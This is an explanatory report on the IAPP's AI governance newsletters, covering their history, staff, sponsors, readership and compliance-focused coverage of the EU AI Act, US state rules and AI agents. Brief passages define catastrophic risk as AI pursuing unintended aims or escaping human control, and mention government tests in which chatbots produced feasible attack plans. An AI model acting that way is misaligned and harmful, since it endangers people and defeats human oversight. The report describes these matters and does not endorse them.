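# The IAPP's AI Governance Dashboard and Daily AI News Coverage

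## What the IAPP is and how its AI newsletters began

The IAPP is a not-for-profit membership association for people who work in privacy, AI governance and "digital responsibility", a loose term for keeping an organisation's use of data and technology within the law and its own rules. It is based in Portsmouth, New Hampshire, and used its full name, the International Association of Privacy Professionals, until September 2024. Each Wednesday it sends the AI Governance Dashboard, a free email newsletter about the laws, policies and controls that governments and organisations apply to building and using AI. It also sends the Daily Dashboard, an email covering both AI and privacy news, from Monday to Friday.

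The IAPP says its community includes more than 100,000 professionals, with members in 155 countries and over 160 local chapters. It runs conferences and training courses and has awarded about 100,000 certifications. It also calls itself "policy neutral". According to an older background sheet, Grant Thornton's *IAPP (The International Association of Privacy Professionals)*, this means the association does not lobby for or advocate any position on privacy issues.

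### From privacy officers to AI governance

In 2000, most large companies had no privacy officer and the association had about 100 members, according to McGrail's in-house history, *17 years, 30,000 members, and no end in sight*. Agnes Bundy Scanlan, the first chair of its board, worked at Fleet Bank. When the bank's HR director suggested that she apply for the job of privacy officer, she asked what a privacy officer was. Scanlan later hired J. Trevor Hughes, then a privacy lawyer at a technology company, to run the association. According to Business NH Magazine's *After 25 Years, IAPP Leader Sees Demand Skyrocketing*, Hughes said the association had 300 members and no headquarters at the time.

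The IAPP grew as new privacy laws gave more employers a reason to pay someone to interpret them. The United States passed a financial privacy law in 1999, California brought in the first data breach notification law in 2003, and the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) then put duties on almost any business that handled Europeans' data. *IAPP Explores the Future of the Privacy Profession*, a page from the law firm Hunton, reported over 6,500 members in 50 countries at the tenth anniversary in 2010. The 30,000th member joined in 2017, and by the early 2020s the IAPP had 75,000 members and a staff of 240, according to Business NH Magazine.

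McGrail's profile of that 30,000th member gives a fair idea of whom the IAPP writes for. Sepideh Javaherian managed projects for a telecoms association in Brussels and had no formal training in data protection. Her job had come to include it, so she joined the IAPP to find out what the GDPR required and signed up for a course. Many members are lawyers or full-time privacy officers, but others come from human resources, marketing or IT and have taken on data protection as an added duty. These readers want to know which rules apply to their employer, when they take effect and what to do about them. The IAPP had been telling them this for more than two decades before it turned to AI.

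### The launch of May 2023

On 10 May 2023, a little under six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the IAPP announced the AI Governance Center. In its press release, the IAPP (2023) promised a weekly newsletter, an annual conference starting in Boston that November, and a training course with its own certification. In a letter to members the same day, the association said that its board had approved the centre unanimously. It asked members to sign up for the newsletter and to warn their teams that they needed to learn the new field.

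The centre started with 17 outside advisers. Five were chief privacy officers, at Microsoft, Google, IBM, eBay and the sports retailer Fanatics. The others included law firm partners, academics and officials from the United States and Singapore. Bloomberg Government's *Microsoft, Google Join AI Advisory Board to Prep Oversight Teams* (2023) treated the launch as a training initiative that added to the certificates the association already offered to job-seekers.

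Hughes argued in the release that privacy professionals should take on AI because they had experience they could carry over. The release cited a survey that the association had run with the advisory firm FTI Consulting. Over 50% of respondents who were designing an approach to AI governance were building it on top of a privacy programme. Over 40% were using existing privacy assessments to manage AI risk.

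The second figure reflects a narrower finding than the release's wording suggests. According to the notice for *Report on responsible AI and privacy governance* (2023), an IAPP web conference on the findings, 40% of organisations were building algorithmic impact assessments on top of privacy impact assessments. A privacy impact assessment is a written check that an organisation makes before it uses personal data in a new way. It covers the data, the purpose, the possible harm to the people concerned, and the safeguards. An algorithmic impact assessment covers similar questions about an automated system, such as whether it treats some groups worse than others. An organisation can reuse a privacy form for this without having its AI risks under control.

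The survey behind the IAPP's *Privacy and AI Governance Report* (2023) also had a narrow base. It drew on interviews with organisations in six industries and on workshops and polling with 120 "privacy thought leaders" at the IAPP's leadership retreat in July 2022. People who attend such a retreat probably work at organisations with strong privacy programmes, and this one took place before ChatGPT was released. The figures are therefore decent evidence of what well-organised privacy departments were doing in 2022, but weak evidence about organisations in general.

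Most respondents had not got far. According to CPO Magazine's *IAPP Report*, about 20% were having real early success, building on strong privacy programmes, while 70% were about to begin or part of the way through and 10% had no plans. In the same article, harmful bias came first among their concerns, followed by poor governance inside the organisation and the lack of clear law. These are the concerns of organisations that use AI and might be held responsible for it, and they predated the newsletter.

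The IAPP surveyed its global membership in spring 2023 for its *Professionalizing Organizational AI Governance Report*. AI governance ranked second among the strategic priorities of privacy departments, up from ninth in 2022. In 57% of cases, the privacy department had taken on extra responsibility for AI. A third of respondents named a lack of professional training and certification as a problem. The IAPP was preparing to sell both, so it was measuring demand for its own product among its own members, though that doesn't make the finding false.

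The Boston conference filled up at 1,200 people, many of them lawyers, technologists and policy advisers (Marathe, 2023, *In Case You Missed It*). The exam for the new Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional (AIGP) certificate opened in March 2024 (Jacob, 2024, *IAPP Launches New AI Governance Professional Certification*). On 23 September 2024 the IAPP rewrote its mission to cover "the professions of privacy, AI governance and digital responsibility", opened a centre for cybersecurity law and replaced its full name with its initials (IAPP, 2024).

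The IAPP also had a defensive reason to take up AI. Bloomberg Law's *Data Privacy Leaders Confront Identity Crisis as AI Takes Hold* (2025) reported that new senior jobs devoted only to privacy were becoming scarcer and that existing ones were taking on AI duties. An association of privacy officers that ignored AI would have served a shrinking profession. By spring 2026, *IAPP Global Summit puts focus on technology's human cost*, by the MLex reporters Hughes, Dinzeo and colleagues (2026), described the association's main annual gathering as focused equally on privacy and AI.

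### The newsletters and their schedule

The date of the first AI Governance Dashboard does not appear to be public. It falls between the launch in May 2023 and 2024, when a menu on the IAPP website advertising that year's conferences still labeled the newsletter "New". No complete issue seems to be openly available either, so anyone who wants to read one, with its mix of headlines, columns and announcements, has to subscribe. The association republishes some of the columns on its website, with a note at the end saying where they first ran.

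Access seems to have widened early on. The day after the launch, *The IAPP AI Governance Center* (Hughes, 2023), the notice for a live video event, presented the newsletter as something IAPP members would get. By July 2026 the IAPP was calling it "a free weekly IAPP newsletter".

In mid-2026 the IAPP offered twelve email lists, seven of them for news. The table lists the regional digests under their titles from around 2024.

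| Newsletter | When it goes out | What it carries |
|---|---|---|
| AI Governance Dashboard | Every Wednesday | News and developments in AI governance |
| Daily Dashboard | Monday to Friday | The day's main headlines on privacy, AI governance and digital responsibility worldwide |
| Asia-Pacific Dashboard Digest | Fridays | The same fields, for the Asia-Pacific region |
| Canada Dashboard Digest | Fridays | The same fields, for Canada |
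| Europe Data Protection Digest | Fridays | European data protection, AI governance and digital responsibility |
| U.S. Privacy Digest | Fridays | The same fields, for the United States |
| Latin America Dashboard Digest | First Tuesday of the month | The same fields, for Latin America, in Spanish |

The other five lists carry job postings and announcements of events, courses and local meetings. The news lists also carry some promotion. On its sign-up page, the IAPP tells readers that the AI Governance Dashboard will help them follow the news and "learn about our new offerings".

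AI news reaches subscribers through more than one of these emails. A reader in Toronto might see the same development as a headline in the Daily Dashboard on Tuesday, in the AI newsletter on Wednesday and in the Canadian digest on Friday. Only the Wednesday email is devoted to AI. Judging by a column by the IAPP's country leader for Canada (IAPP, 2025), the newsletter usually opens with an article by Ashley Casovan, who runs the AI Governance Center.

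### News, analysis, opinion and member-only pieces

Four kinds of label or format matter for reading these emails properly.

The news item is the shortest format. According to IAPP's *The Daily Dashboard*, the Daily Dashboard round-up includes the association's own reporting. An entry typically has a headline, a sentence or two of summary and a link marked "Full Story". One entry from 2023 summarises Zweifel-Keegan's column *A view from DC*, on efforts to slow down generative AI, in a single sentence. A subscriber who only skims the email therefore learns that something has happened but little about why it matters.

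An analysis piece explains a law, a ruling or a technical practice at length, usually with advice on what to do about it. "How to track AI use and meet GDPR obligations effectively" is a typical headline. Outside professionals can write these pieces, which the IAPP requires to be 1,200 to 1,600 words long, in the third person and free of promotion. They can't include text from a generative AI tool without prior written consent. The IAPP's editors check the facts, and the editorial director makes the final decision on publication.

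Opinion columns are signed and may take a side. In a note above them, the IAPP states that it is policy neutral and publishes the columns to give members a range of views. A column therefore doesn't represent the IAPP's position, even when the columnist is on its staff. Casovan's articles for the Wednesday newsletter are opinion columns.

The "Member" label means that access to an article is restricted to members, and it can appear alongside another label. Of the fourteen latest articles in the IAPP's *News* listing in early December 2026, nine were analysis, all restricted to members. The four opinion columns and an unlabelled report on possible delays to a package of changes to EU digital law were unrestricted. This small sample suggests that readers who take the free emails but don't pay for membership will see the columns in full but the analysis, which has the most practical detail,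 mostly as headlines.

### High-risk systems, frontier models and catastrophic risk

The IAPP's *AI Governance in Practice Report 2024* (2024) defines AI governance broadly, as the combination of principles, laws, standards, processes and other tools that apply across the design, development, deployment and use of AI. It lists bias, misinformation, privacy violations and confusion about how the technology works as examples of the dangers, and says these are only a small fraction of the possible risks. Because the definition could cover almost any danger from AI, three narrower terms help to show which dangers a given article discusses.

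**High-risk system** is a legal category in the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI. It covers systems used in the areas listed in Annex III, such as hiring or education, and systems that form part of products under the safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices. Companies that make and use these systems have strict duties. A 2026 amendment postponed the deadlines for these duties to December 2027 for the Annex III group and August 2028 for the Annex I group, as Casovan explained to subscribers that July in *Notes from the AI Governance Center*.

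A **frontier model** is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The group changes as developers release stronger models, so a model may lose this status within a year. Only a handful of companies build frontier models. Most IAPP members work for organisations that at most buy access to one.

**Catastrophic risk** is the risk that advanced AI causes mass harm or escapes human control. It covers deliberate misuse, such as developing a biological weapon, and alignment failures, where a model pursues aims its developers did not intend and cannot easily correct.

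"High-risk" and "catastrophic" describe different things. A program that sorts job applications can be high-risk under the Act even though nobody expects it to cause a disaster. A frontier model with dangerous abilities in biology may fall outside the high-risk category, because the Act deals with general-purpose models under separate rules.

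## Who writes the newsletters, who pays for them and who reads them

The IAPP has a small newsroom, and its emails rely heavily on other people's reporting. On an older staff page, the IAPP called the Daily Dashboard "the privacy industry's premier clipping service", meaning that it collects and passes on articles from other outlets. The page lists 14 publications staff, only two of whom have the title of staff writer. Because the page covers only privacy and data protection, it probably predates the AI newsletter, and the team's size may have changed since.

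### How an item reaches the inbox

For a clipped item, the IAPP writes little more than a short summary and a link. For other stories, its own journalists write an article, published on the website without an "Opinion" or "Analysis" label. They often start from a document or speech that is already public. In September 2026, staff writer Lexie White's *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* covered an open essay by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. In October, White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* was based on a text that EU governments had agreed. In November, news editor Joe Duball's *McGrath unpacks European Commission's stance on digital rulebook updates* reported on what a European commissioner had told the IAPP's congress in Brussels.

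IAPP managers write many of the opinion columns and publish them on the days the newsletters go out. Casovan published a column on Wednesday 2 December 2026, the day the AI Governance Dashboard goes out. Zweifel-Keegan, the IAPP's managing director in Washington, published one that Friday, when the U.S. digest goes out. Kris Klein writes for Canadian readers, also on Fridays. His byline on an October column for the IAPP lists him as country leader for Canada and a partner at the law firm nNovation.

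Outside professionals supply the rest. They first send the IAPP a summary of one or two paragraphs, with their job title, employer and relevant expertise. If the editors accept the finished article, the author can't publish it elsewhere for seven days. The IAPP offers authors an audience and continuing professional education credits, which count towards keeping an IAPP certification.

Contributors may also use AI tools. The IAPP's *AI use policy for contributors*, last updated in August 2026, lets them correct or translate their own writing with a tool without telling anyone. If a tool produced the first version of a passage, they must disclose that to the IAPP, cite it and keep records. A human has to review the article before submission, and the article can't derive substantially from AI output. The policy is looser than the general guidelines for articles, which ask for written consent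 in advance, because it allows disclosed use unless the IAPP has told the contributor otherwise.

An article on the website doesn't automatically get into an email. In *How to contribute to The Privacy Advisor*, an older guide for writers, Angelique Carson explained that the editors often also ran contributed stories in the Daily Dashboard but did not guarantee it. The editors combine the news with the IAPP's own announcements, such as the training products and classes listed on the *AI Governance Dashboard* sign-up page.

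### The editors and columnists

Jedidiah Bracy is the most senior editor, a position that gives him the final decision on outside submissions. According to the IAPP's *Jedidiah Bracy* page, he was already signing notes in the U.S. digest as editorial director in May 2022. He still had that title in early 2026, when he interviewed a law firm partner about the coming year in *A look ahead at digital policy in 2026 with Omer Tene* (Bracy, 2026).

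Duball has the clearest link to the daily email. An older IAPP biography, *Joseph Duball*, describes him as helping to produce the Daily Dashboard and the European, Canadian and Asia-Pacific digests. He previously spent six years as a newspaper sports journalist. White is not on the old staff page, but both of her 2026 articles list her as a staff writer.

The IAPP doesn't appear to publicly name an editor of the AI Governance Dashboard. Casovan is most visibly connected with it, because she usually writes the opening article. The IAPP (2023) announced her appointment that October, five months after promising the newsletter. She had been director of data and digital for the Canadian government, where she led work on a national policy for responsible AI, and then executive director of the non-profit Responsible AI Institute.

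According to her IAPP biography, Ashley Casovan, the newsletter's main columnist, is the association's "primary thought leader and public voice" on AI governance and gives strategic direction to the Center's content, which is a different job from a news editor's. The unit she runs also offers training, certification and events, so she has a professional interest in the success of the products that the newsletter promotes.

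Outside lawyers also have a formal advisory role. Charmian Aw, a partner at the law firm Hogan Lovells, contributes to the Asia-Pacific digest and joined the IAPP's Publications Advisory Board in 2026, according to episode notes on Play Podcasts from early that year.

### What "policy neutral" covers

The editor's note above the December columns by Casovan and Zweifel-Keegan refers to "opinion pieces", while the note above articles by outsiders refers to "contributed opinion pieces". Klein's column has the "contributed" wording, although he is an IAPP country leader.

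In both versions, the association claims neutrality only for itself, so individual writers are free to argue. In her December column, Casovan argued that the people who buy, use and govern AI should help shape it, along with the developers of frontier models. Many IAPP members do that work, so her argument also supports the view that their profession is important.

The IAPP can take no position on how strict a law should be and still benefit financially when it passes, because employers then need people who understand it. The association grew this way as privacy laws spread. The editor's note doesn't cover this financial interest or how the editors choose stories.

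### Advertising, training and corporate supporters

Subscribers don't pay for the emails, but the IAPP sells advertising, and an older IAPP page for advertisers offered display ads in the Daily Dashboard. The page promised an audience "with purchasing power", on the grounds that more than half of the people at IAPP events recommended or made final buying decisions. *Sponsorship opportunities*, an older IAPP prospectus, also listed placements in two other emails and speaking sessions at conferences. It is unclear whether the AI Governance Dashboard carries paid advertising.

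Companies can also sponsor research publications. On its current *Sponsorship and advertising* page, the IAPP invites them to do so and become "synonymous with the knowledge that defines our profession." A sponsored report may then appear in the newsletters as a resource, so it is worth checking who sponsored a report before relying on its figures.

The AIGP certification gives the IAPP a direct interest in AI news. On the IAPP's *AI governance* page, the newsletter sign-up sits above a promotion for the certification. Each email about a new legal duty also reminds readers that they might need training. In *45 Global Organizations Commit to Training AI Governance Professionals* (2023), the IAPP press release that launched the AIGP course, Trevor Hughes cited the association's own research to support the need for training. He said 60% of organisations had set up an AI governance function or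 were likely to within a year, while only 20% had a designated AI governance professional.

The same release introduced the AI Governance Center's 45 "foundational supporters", organisations that had backed the new profession. More than 40 of them had together committed to training over 1,000 employees. The supporters included Google, Microsoft and IBM, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. They also included law firms such as Baker McKenzie and DLA Piper, and companies that sell software for managing privacy or AI, such as Credo AI, Enzai and Transcend. Many of the others, including Pfizer, Walgreen and Air New Zealand, mainly use AI that other companies build.

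OneTrust, a large compliance software company, joined a month later. OneTrust (2023) used the announcement to advertise its new AI governance product, which helps companies list their AI systems, assess the risks and fill in templates for laws such as the EU AI Act. It named Vodafone, another foundational supporter, as a customer. Companies like OneTrust benefit when employers treat AI risk as something to record and assess with software.

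Large technology companies were also represented on the Center's first advisory board. Its members included Julie Brill of Microsoft, Keith Enright of Google and Christina Montgomery of IBM, according to Bloomberg Law's report on the launch. All three ran privacy at companies that were selling AI. The board's job was to work with the Center as a whole, and there is no sign that it reviewed newsletter articles.

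The IAPP has kept using this model. Its AI in Legal Services Advisory Board, set up to support a newer programme on AI in legal work, includes lawyers from the firms Orrick and K&L Gates and an executive from the software company Oracle.

### Do these interests affect the coverage?

There is no public evidence that an advertiser, sponsor or supporter has ordered, changed or blocked an article. The writers also publish things that supporters might dislike. In his column of 4 December 2026, Zweifel-Keegan described US government tests in which four leading chatbots produced feasible plans for harmful attacks. One of them was Gemini, made by Google, which was a foundational supporter in 2023. The column is some evidence that supporters can't keep bad news out, but it doesn't rule out pressure in other cases.

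A November 2026 article is better evidence that the IAPP applies its rule against promotion loosely. The contributor guidelines say articles should not be "in any way promotional". *What AI governance demands of the teams putting it into practice* gives sensible advice, such as assigning an owner to each use of AI and reassessing suppliers when they add new features. But Ivan Houlihan, who wrote it, is a senior vice president at IDA Ireland, the agency that attracts foreign companies to Ireland. The article also describes how the agency connects companies with talent, research partners and funding, quotes its chief executive, and closes with its work for American firms.

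The article also praised an IAPP conference in its opening paragraph. It was 768 words long and written in the first person, so it didn't follow the guidelines on length or style either. The editors may therefore apply different standards to opinion pieces. Nothing suggests that IDA Ireland paid for the article. Readers could see Houlihan's employer in the byline and the "Opinion" label above the headline, and give the sales pitch less weight.

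The IAPP's self-promotion is easier to find. Duball reported from its Brussels congress, and Casovan's December column discussed the congress and a panel she had joined there. The first item on her reading list was the IAPP's own *Digital Risk Report 2026*. These choices can be justified editorially, since a European commissioner's plans for digital law are news wherever he announces them, but they also advertise the IAPP's events and research to people who might pay for them.

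The IAPP limits this risk by requiring contributors to name their employers, labelling opinion and having editors check the facts. Funders such as law firms, software vendors and developers of frontier models may also want different rules, which makes it harder for any one of them to sway the coverage. The IAPP is policy-neutral and has members on every side, so it would risk losing some of them if it openly favoured one side.

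These safeguards work best for a single article with a named author. They do less about the choice of subjects, because readers can't tell from a byline which stories the editors left out. The IAPP's readers and almost everyone who pays it have a use for compliance news, so the editors could give it a great deal of space without any pressure from advertisers. To find out whether advertisers influence the choice, a researcher would need a long run of complete issues and a list of the sponsors at the time.

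### What is known about the readers

The IAPP's audience figures come from pages it wrote to attract advertisers. They are probably a fair guide to the size of the audience, but they cover different groups of people.

| Figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| More than 90,000 | IAPP members, across 150 countries | Current advertising page |
| More than 70,000 | Subscribers whom IAPP "news and research" reaches each day | Current advertising page |
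| More than 65,000 | Privacy professionals receiving the Daily Dashboard every weekday | Older advertising page |
| 87% | Members who buy privacy management technology | Current advertising page |
| 65% and 48% | Members who use outside legal services and consultants, respectively | Current advertising page |

The membership figure is a little lower than the "more than 100,000 professionals" in 155 countries that the IAPP gives elsewhere. The advertising page may be out of date, or the larger figure may include people who aren't paying members. Either way, membership has grown since May 2023, when Bloomberg Law put it at 80,000.

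Subscribers and members are overlapping but different groups, because anyone can sign up for the free emails and members don't have to. Even if all 70,000 daily subscribers were members, roughly 20,000 members would not be receiving the daily news. The rise from 65,000 to 70,000 is not necessarily growth in the Daily Dashboard, because the newer figure covers "news and research" and may include other products.

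These figures don't measure how many people open the emails or read past the headlines. The IAPP doesn't seem to publish a subscriber count for the AI Governance Dashboard. The daily figure is not a substitute, since people who want privacy news every morning may not want a weekly email about AI, and some AI specialists may subscribe only to the weekly one.

The IAPP gives no survey date or sample size for the 87% figure. The members counted as technology buyers presumably include people whose employers do the buying. The figure is about privacy software, so it doesn't show how many readers buy AI governance tools.

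There is little independent evidence about readers' jobs, and most of it comes from events. *6 Key Takeaways From the IAPP 2026 Global Summit* (2026), by the law firm Hinshaw & Culbertson, described attendees as regulators, in-house lawyers, privacy officers and technologists. The firm is outside the IAPP and its lawyers attended the summit, but it looks for clients in the same field. The IAPP's first AI governance conference, in 2023, drew a similar crowd.

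Conference audiences probably overrepresent senior staff with travel budgets, because a junior analyst is much more likely to sign up for a free email than to fly to Washington. Still, the event reports and the list of foundational supporters both suggest that a typical reader works on legal or compliance questions at an organisation that uses AI. Researchers who build or test frontier models may subscribe too, but no published figure shows how many.

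## What the newsletters cover and how they frame it

Most of the IAPP's AI articles suit a reader who has to keep an organisation's use of AI lawful and under control. They tend to present a new law or technology in terms of the duties, deadlines and controls it creates for organisations, which could be called "compliance framing".

### Fifteen recent headlines

Complete issues of the newsletters aren't public, so the closest substitute is the News listing on the IAPP website. The count below covers the 14 newest headlines as of 1 December 2026 and one more from the previous day's IAPP listing. The articles date from 18 November to 1 December.

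Each headline counts once, under the most specific subject it names. A headline that names a law goes under that law, even if the article probably gives practical advice too. A headline that doesn't mention AI or automated decisions counts as having no AI content.

| Main subject | Headlines | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No AI content | 7 | "Navigating DROP compliance after 1 Aug." |
| Organisational practice | 5 | "Closing the AI connector blind spot" |
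| Privacy law applied to AI | 2 | "Why privacy law, not AI law, will govern AI agents" |
| US state law | 1 | "Navigating the California and Colorado ADMT rules" |
| EU AI Act | 0 | |
| US federal policy | 0 | |
| Frontier or catastrophic risk | 0 | |

(DROP is California's system for asking data brokers to delete personal data. ADMT stands for automated decision-making technology.)

Only eight of the fifteen headlines are about AI, and five of those concern how organisations should manage it. Some headlines could be classified differently. California's ADMT rules are privacy regulations, so the headline about them could count under privacy law. "World models for lawyers" is under organisational practice because it addresses a profession, but it could also be about frontier technology. In *A view from Brussels*, Isabelle Roccia discussed a congress where AI was one of several topics, but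 her headline didn't mention AI.

The sample is small and covers two weeks that included Thanksgiving. Only one of the articles is a news report, so the count is weak evidence about the clipped stories in the Daily Dashboard. The listing is also not a stable archive. It showed 8,861 results in early June, according to an earlier copy of the IAPP page, but 7,928 in December. The IAPP may have removed articles or filtered some types out. One of the five newest headlines in June mentioned AI.

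The zero counts are especially sensitive to the dates sampled. On 4 December, three days after the listing, Zweifel-Keegan published a column about AI systems that improve themselves. A longer sample would also have included coverage of the AI Act, which the IAPP followed closely earlier in the year.

### The EU AI Act: deadlines and standards

In early 2026 it was unclear when the Act's strictest rules, the duties for high-risk systems, would start. They were due to apply on 2 August, but the European Commission had proposed delaying them until after it confirmed that companies had enough support, such as technical standards and guidelines. The duties would apply six months after that confirmation for Annex III systems, such as hiring tools, and twelve months after it for AI in Annex I products.

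Roccia, the IAPP's managing director for Europe, explained this in a column for the Europe Data Protection Digest. She reported that EU governments and the European Parliament's lead committees preferred fixed dates, and thought that this option might win. It did, so the column is now out of date as a guide to the deadlines. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the current ones:

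| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Prohibited practices and AI literacy |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency rules, and enforcement of the rules already in force |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on systems that generate non-consensual sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material, and the end of a grace period for some older generators of synthetic content |
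| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for Annex III systems |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in Annex I products |

An employer that uses AI to sort job applications therefore has another year before the high-risk duties apply, but it already has to avoid the prohibited practices.

Roccia's column is a clear example of compliance framing. She described the uncertainty as a problem for developers, their customers and regulators, but didn't discuss the sixteen months of legal protection that job applicants lose because of the delay. She did look beyond companies when she covered another proposal, which would stop requiring providers to register certain systems that fall outside the high-risk category. Industry largely welcomed it, but civil society groups and some legislators feared a loophole.

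Technical standards matter because the Act's requirements are broad. A company needs to know, for example, what testing would satisfy a duty to make a system accurate. European standards bodies are writing standards to answer such questions. Once the Commission has accepted a standard and published its reference, a company that follows it is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirement. Roccia noted that the standards work was slower than most people wanted and that a fixed deadline would arrive whether or not the standards were ready.

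In late November, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission about who writes the EU's AI standards and how openly, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). None of the fifteen headlines mentioned her request, although the Daily Dashboard could have linked to a story about it. The issue also matters to compliance officers, who may have to follow rules that their competitors helped write.

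More recent coverage has placed the AI Act among a growing number of EU digital laws. In *Notes from the IAPP Europe* on 3 December, Pliauškaitė described the proposed Digital Fairness Act, a consumer law covering manipulative design, addictive features and unfair personalisation. The proposal overlaps with the AI Act, the GDPR and other laws, so a company with a recommendation system may have to check the same product against all of them.

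### US state laws and the pre-emption dispute

Much of the IAPP's practical coverage is about the states because the United States has no general federal AI law like the EU's. The 20 November column on California and Colorado, which is included in the count, is typical in treating state rules as something to navigate.

California's rules apply from 1 January 2027 to businesses that use automated technology for significant decisions about people, such as whether to hire them or lend them money. These businesses must tell people before using it, let them opt out or appeal to a human, and explain the outcome. California, New York and Illinois also have laws on frontier models, but those put duties on the developers.

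The dispute over pre-emption is about whether federal law should override state AI laws. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order favouring pre-emption. But an executive order can't repeal a state law, and Congress didn't put pre-emption into that year's defence bill. The *AI Governance Handbook*, an online guide available in spring 2026, predicted that state laws would keep multiplying until Congress passed a law or the courts settled the matter. The handbook is a weak source for a forecast, but its prediction is consistent with the IAPP still explaining state rules to its readers that November.

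It is safer for a compliance officer to prepare for the state deadlines, because a business that waits for Congress may miss them. An article about how to comply can leave out the political question of whether fifty sets of rules are better than one.

### Trackers and charts

News items go out of date quickly, and a reader who misses one may not know that a rule exists, so the IAPP also keeps reference tools. Its resource centre lists separate trackers for AI governance bills and privacy bills in the US states. The privacy tracker has a regularly updated map and table.

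The main tool for the AI Act is Fazlioglu's *EU AI Act Compliance Matrix*, a members-only chart. Readers look up an organisation's role, such as provider, deployer (an organisation that uses a system), importer or distributor, to find the articles that apply to it. The chart covers high-risk systems, other AI systems and general-purpose models. Using it is quicker than searching the Act itself, particularly for a company that builds one system and buys another.

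These tools also need checking. The PDF edition of the IAPP's *Global AI Law and Policy Tracker* dates from January 2026, six months before the EU postponed its high-risk deadlines. Fazlioglu updated the matrix in October to include the postponement, but gave 7 July as the amendment's publication date. The law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* gives 24 July, with entry into force three days later. The difference doesn't affect the deadlines in the table above. Anyone who can't open the matrix can get a short free overview from the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), which the Parliament's research service updated in October 2026.

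### Will privacy law govern AI agents?

An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks with some independence, such as looking up a customer's records and issuing a refund. Kyoungsic Min argued in *The ADM moment* on 30 November that privacy law will do more than AI law to regulate such systems. Min is the IAPP's country leader for South Korea and a lawyer at the privacy company VeraSafe.

Min's argument is partly about timing. Min says an AI act mainly controls how a system enters the market, while privacy law applies each time someone processes personal data. Because an agent may act in unforeseen ways after its release, Min thinks a law that applies to each action suits agents better.

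Min also argued that the two kinds of law require human involvement for different reasons. AI acts require it so that a person can catch the machine's mistakes. That reason becomes less persuasive if the machine makes fewer mistakes than the person. Privacy law requires it to protect people's control over decisions about their own lives. Someone could reasonably want a human to hear an appeal over a lost job even if the software is more accurate.

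Recent legal changes give this view some support. Besides the California rules, Min pointed to an Australian requirement that starts on 10 December 2026. From that date, organisations covered by the country's Privacy Act must disclose in their privacy policies how computer programs use personal information in decisions that significantly affect people. European data protection authorities have also chosen automated recruitment decisions as a topic for coordinated enforcement in 2027.

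But Min overstates the contrast. The EU AI Act also imposes ongoing duties on deployers of high-risk systems while the systems are in use. Its human oversight rules are meant to limit harm to health, safety and fundamental rights, so the reason for them would remain even if systems became more accurate. Privacy law also does little to address the serious damage an agent can do without processing personal data, such as deleting a company's software.

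In *When 'agentic AI' meets data protection law*, an IAPP analysis from September, Minssen argued that AI agents challenge the basic assumptions of privacy law. One of these is purpose limitation, the rule that an organisation should collect data for a stated purpose and not reuse it for an incompatible one. This rule is hard to apply to an agent that plans its own steps towards an open-ended goal, because its user may not know in advance what data it will need.

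Outside the IAPP, Hahn and Alva (2026) took a position between these two in *Privacy by Architecture Makes AI Compliance Work*. They agreed that ordinary privacy law applies to AI, but thought that the traditional way of complying, with written policies on collecting and sharing data, wouldn't be enough. An agent might take more data than its task needs and act before the user understands what has happened. They wanted developers to build the limits into the system itself.

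This view seems the most convincing. Privacy law covers many of the things agents do, but a legal duty won't stop an agent from opening the wrong file. The IAPP published both sides, Min and Minssen, though only members can read the full articles. Min's conclusion is also welcome to an association of privacy professionals.

### From a general worry to a list of tasks

Houlihan's opinion piece of 10 November is a good example of compliance framing. It promotes Ireland's investment agency, where he works, but its method is useful.

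He starts from concerns that came up at an IAPP conference: risk, accountability, whether a company can audit its AI, and human oversight. He then asks for three things for each use of AI, namely a responsible owner, a risk assessment and evidence to support its approval. Suppose a phone company uses an assistant that drafts replies to customers, and the supplier adds a feature that lets it change their account settings. Applied to this case, his advice would work roughly as follows:

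1. **Name an owner.** The head of customer service, say, takes responsibility for the assistant and decides whether the new feature needs a fresh review. It does, because the original assessment covered a tool that could only write drafts.
2. **Assess the risks.** The team records which customer data the agent can reach and how the company will use its outputs. It also asks whether the supplier keeps the data or trains models on it.
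3. **Limit what the agent can do.** The company might let it change a billing address but require a person to approve a cancelled contract. Someone monitors the agent and has both the authority and the technical means to stop it.
4. **Keep evidence.** The company files the assessment, the name of the person who approved the feature and the reasons. It also keeps enough information to work out later what the agent did to a customer's account.
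5. **Practise and review.** Staff run an exercise to see whether they know whom to tell when something goes wrong. The owner reopens the assessment when the supplier changes the product again.

A compliance officer can use this list in a meeting to assign tasks. It also covers new features added to software the company approved years ago, which are easy to miss.

Houlihan doesn't say how much risk would be too much, or what evidence should lead a company to reject the feature, so a team could complete every step and still approve a bad idea. He also writes from the perspective of a company that uses AI. The phone company can ask its supplier how the underlying model was trained and tested, but it usually can't check the answers, and its own controls won't make the model safer for anyone else.

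### The criticism that governance becomes paperwork

The IAPP has published criticism of this approach. In *AI governance beyond compliance* (August 2026), Bhavanishankar Ravindra argued that a system can meet every procedural requirement and still reduce people's ability to think and decide for themselves. He described offices where employees formally approve decisions and remain accountable for them, but in practice defer to the software because disagreeing with it has come to seem unreasonable.

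Ravindra drew on his experience in disability advocacy and public systems and didn't offer a way to measure the loss of agency, but the problem he describes is real. Psychologists call trusting a machine's recommendation too readily "automation bias", and it seriously weakens any control that depends on human review, including the human approval in the phone company example.

In October, Daniel Alfredo Zamudio Lopez, who manages projects at Santander Bank in North America, made almost the opposite complaint. In *Applying the minimization principle to AI governance*, he criticised organisations that apply the same process to every use of AI. Several departments add their own checks out of caution, without coordinating them, and the extra work delays useful projects. He wanted companies to fit the controls to the risks of each use. This is sensible as long as the person who decides that a use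 is low-risk isn't also under pressure to launch it.

The usual reply is that accountability depends on records. If nobody wrote down who approved a system and what they knew, it is very hard to investigate a failure or hold anyone responsible. Ravindra himself accepted that documented controls and audit trails are important to responsible governance.

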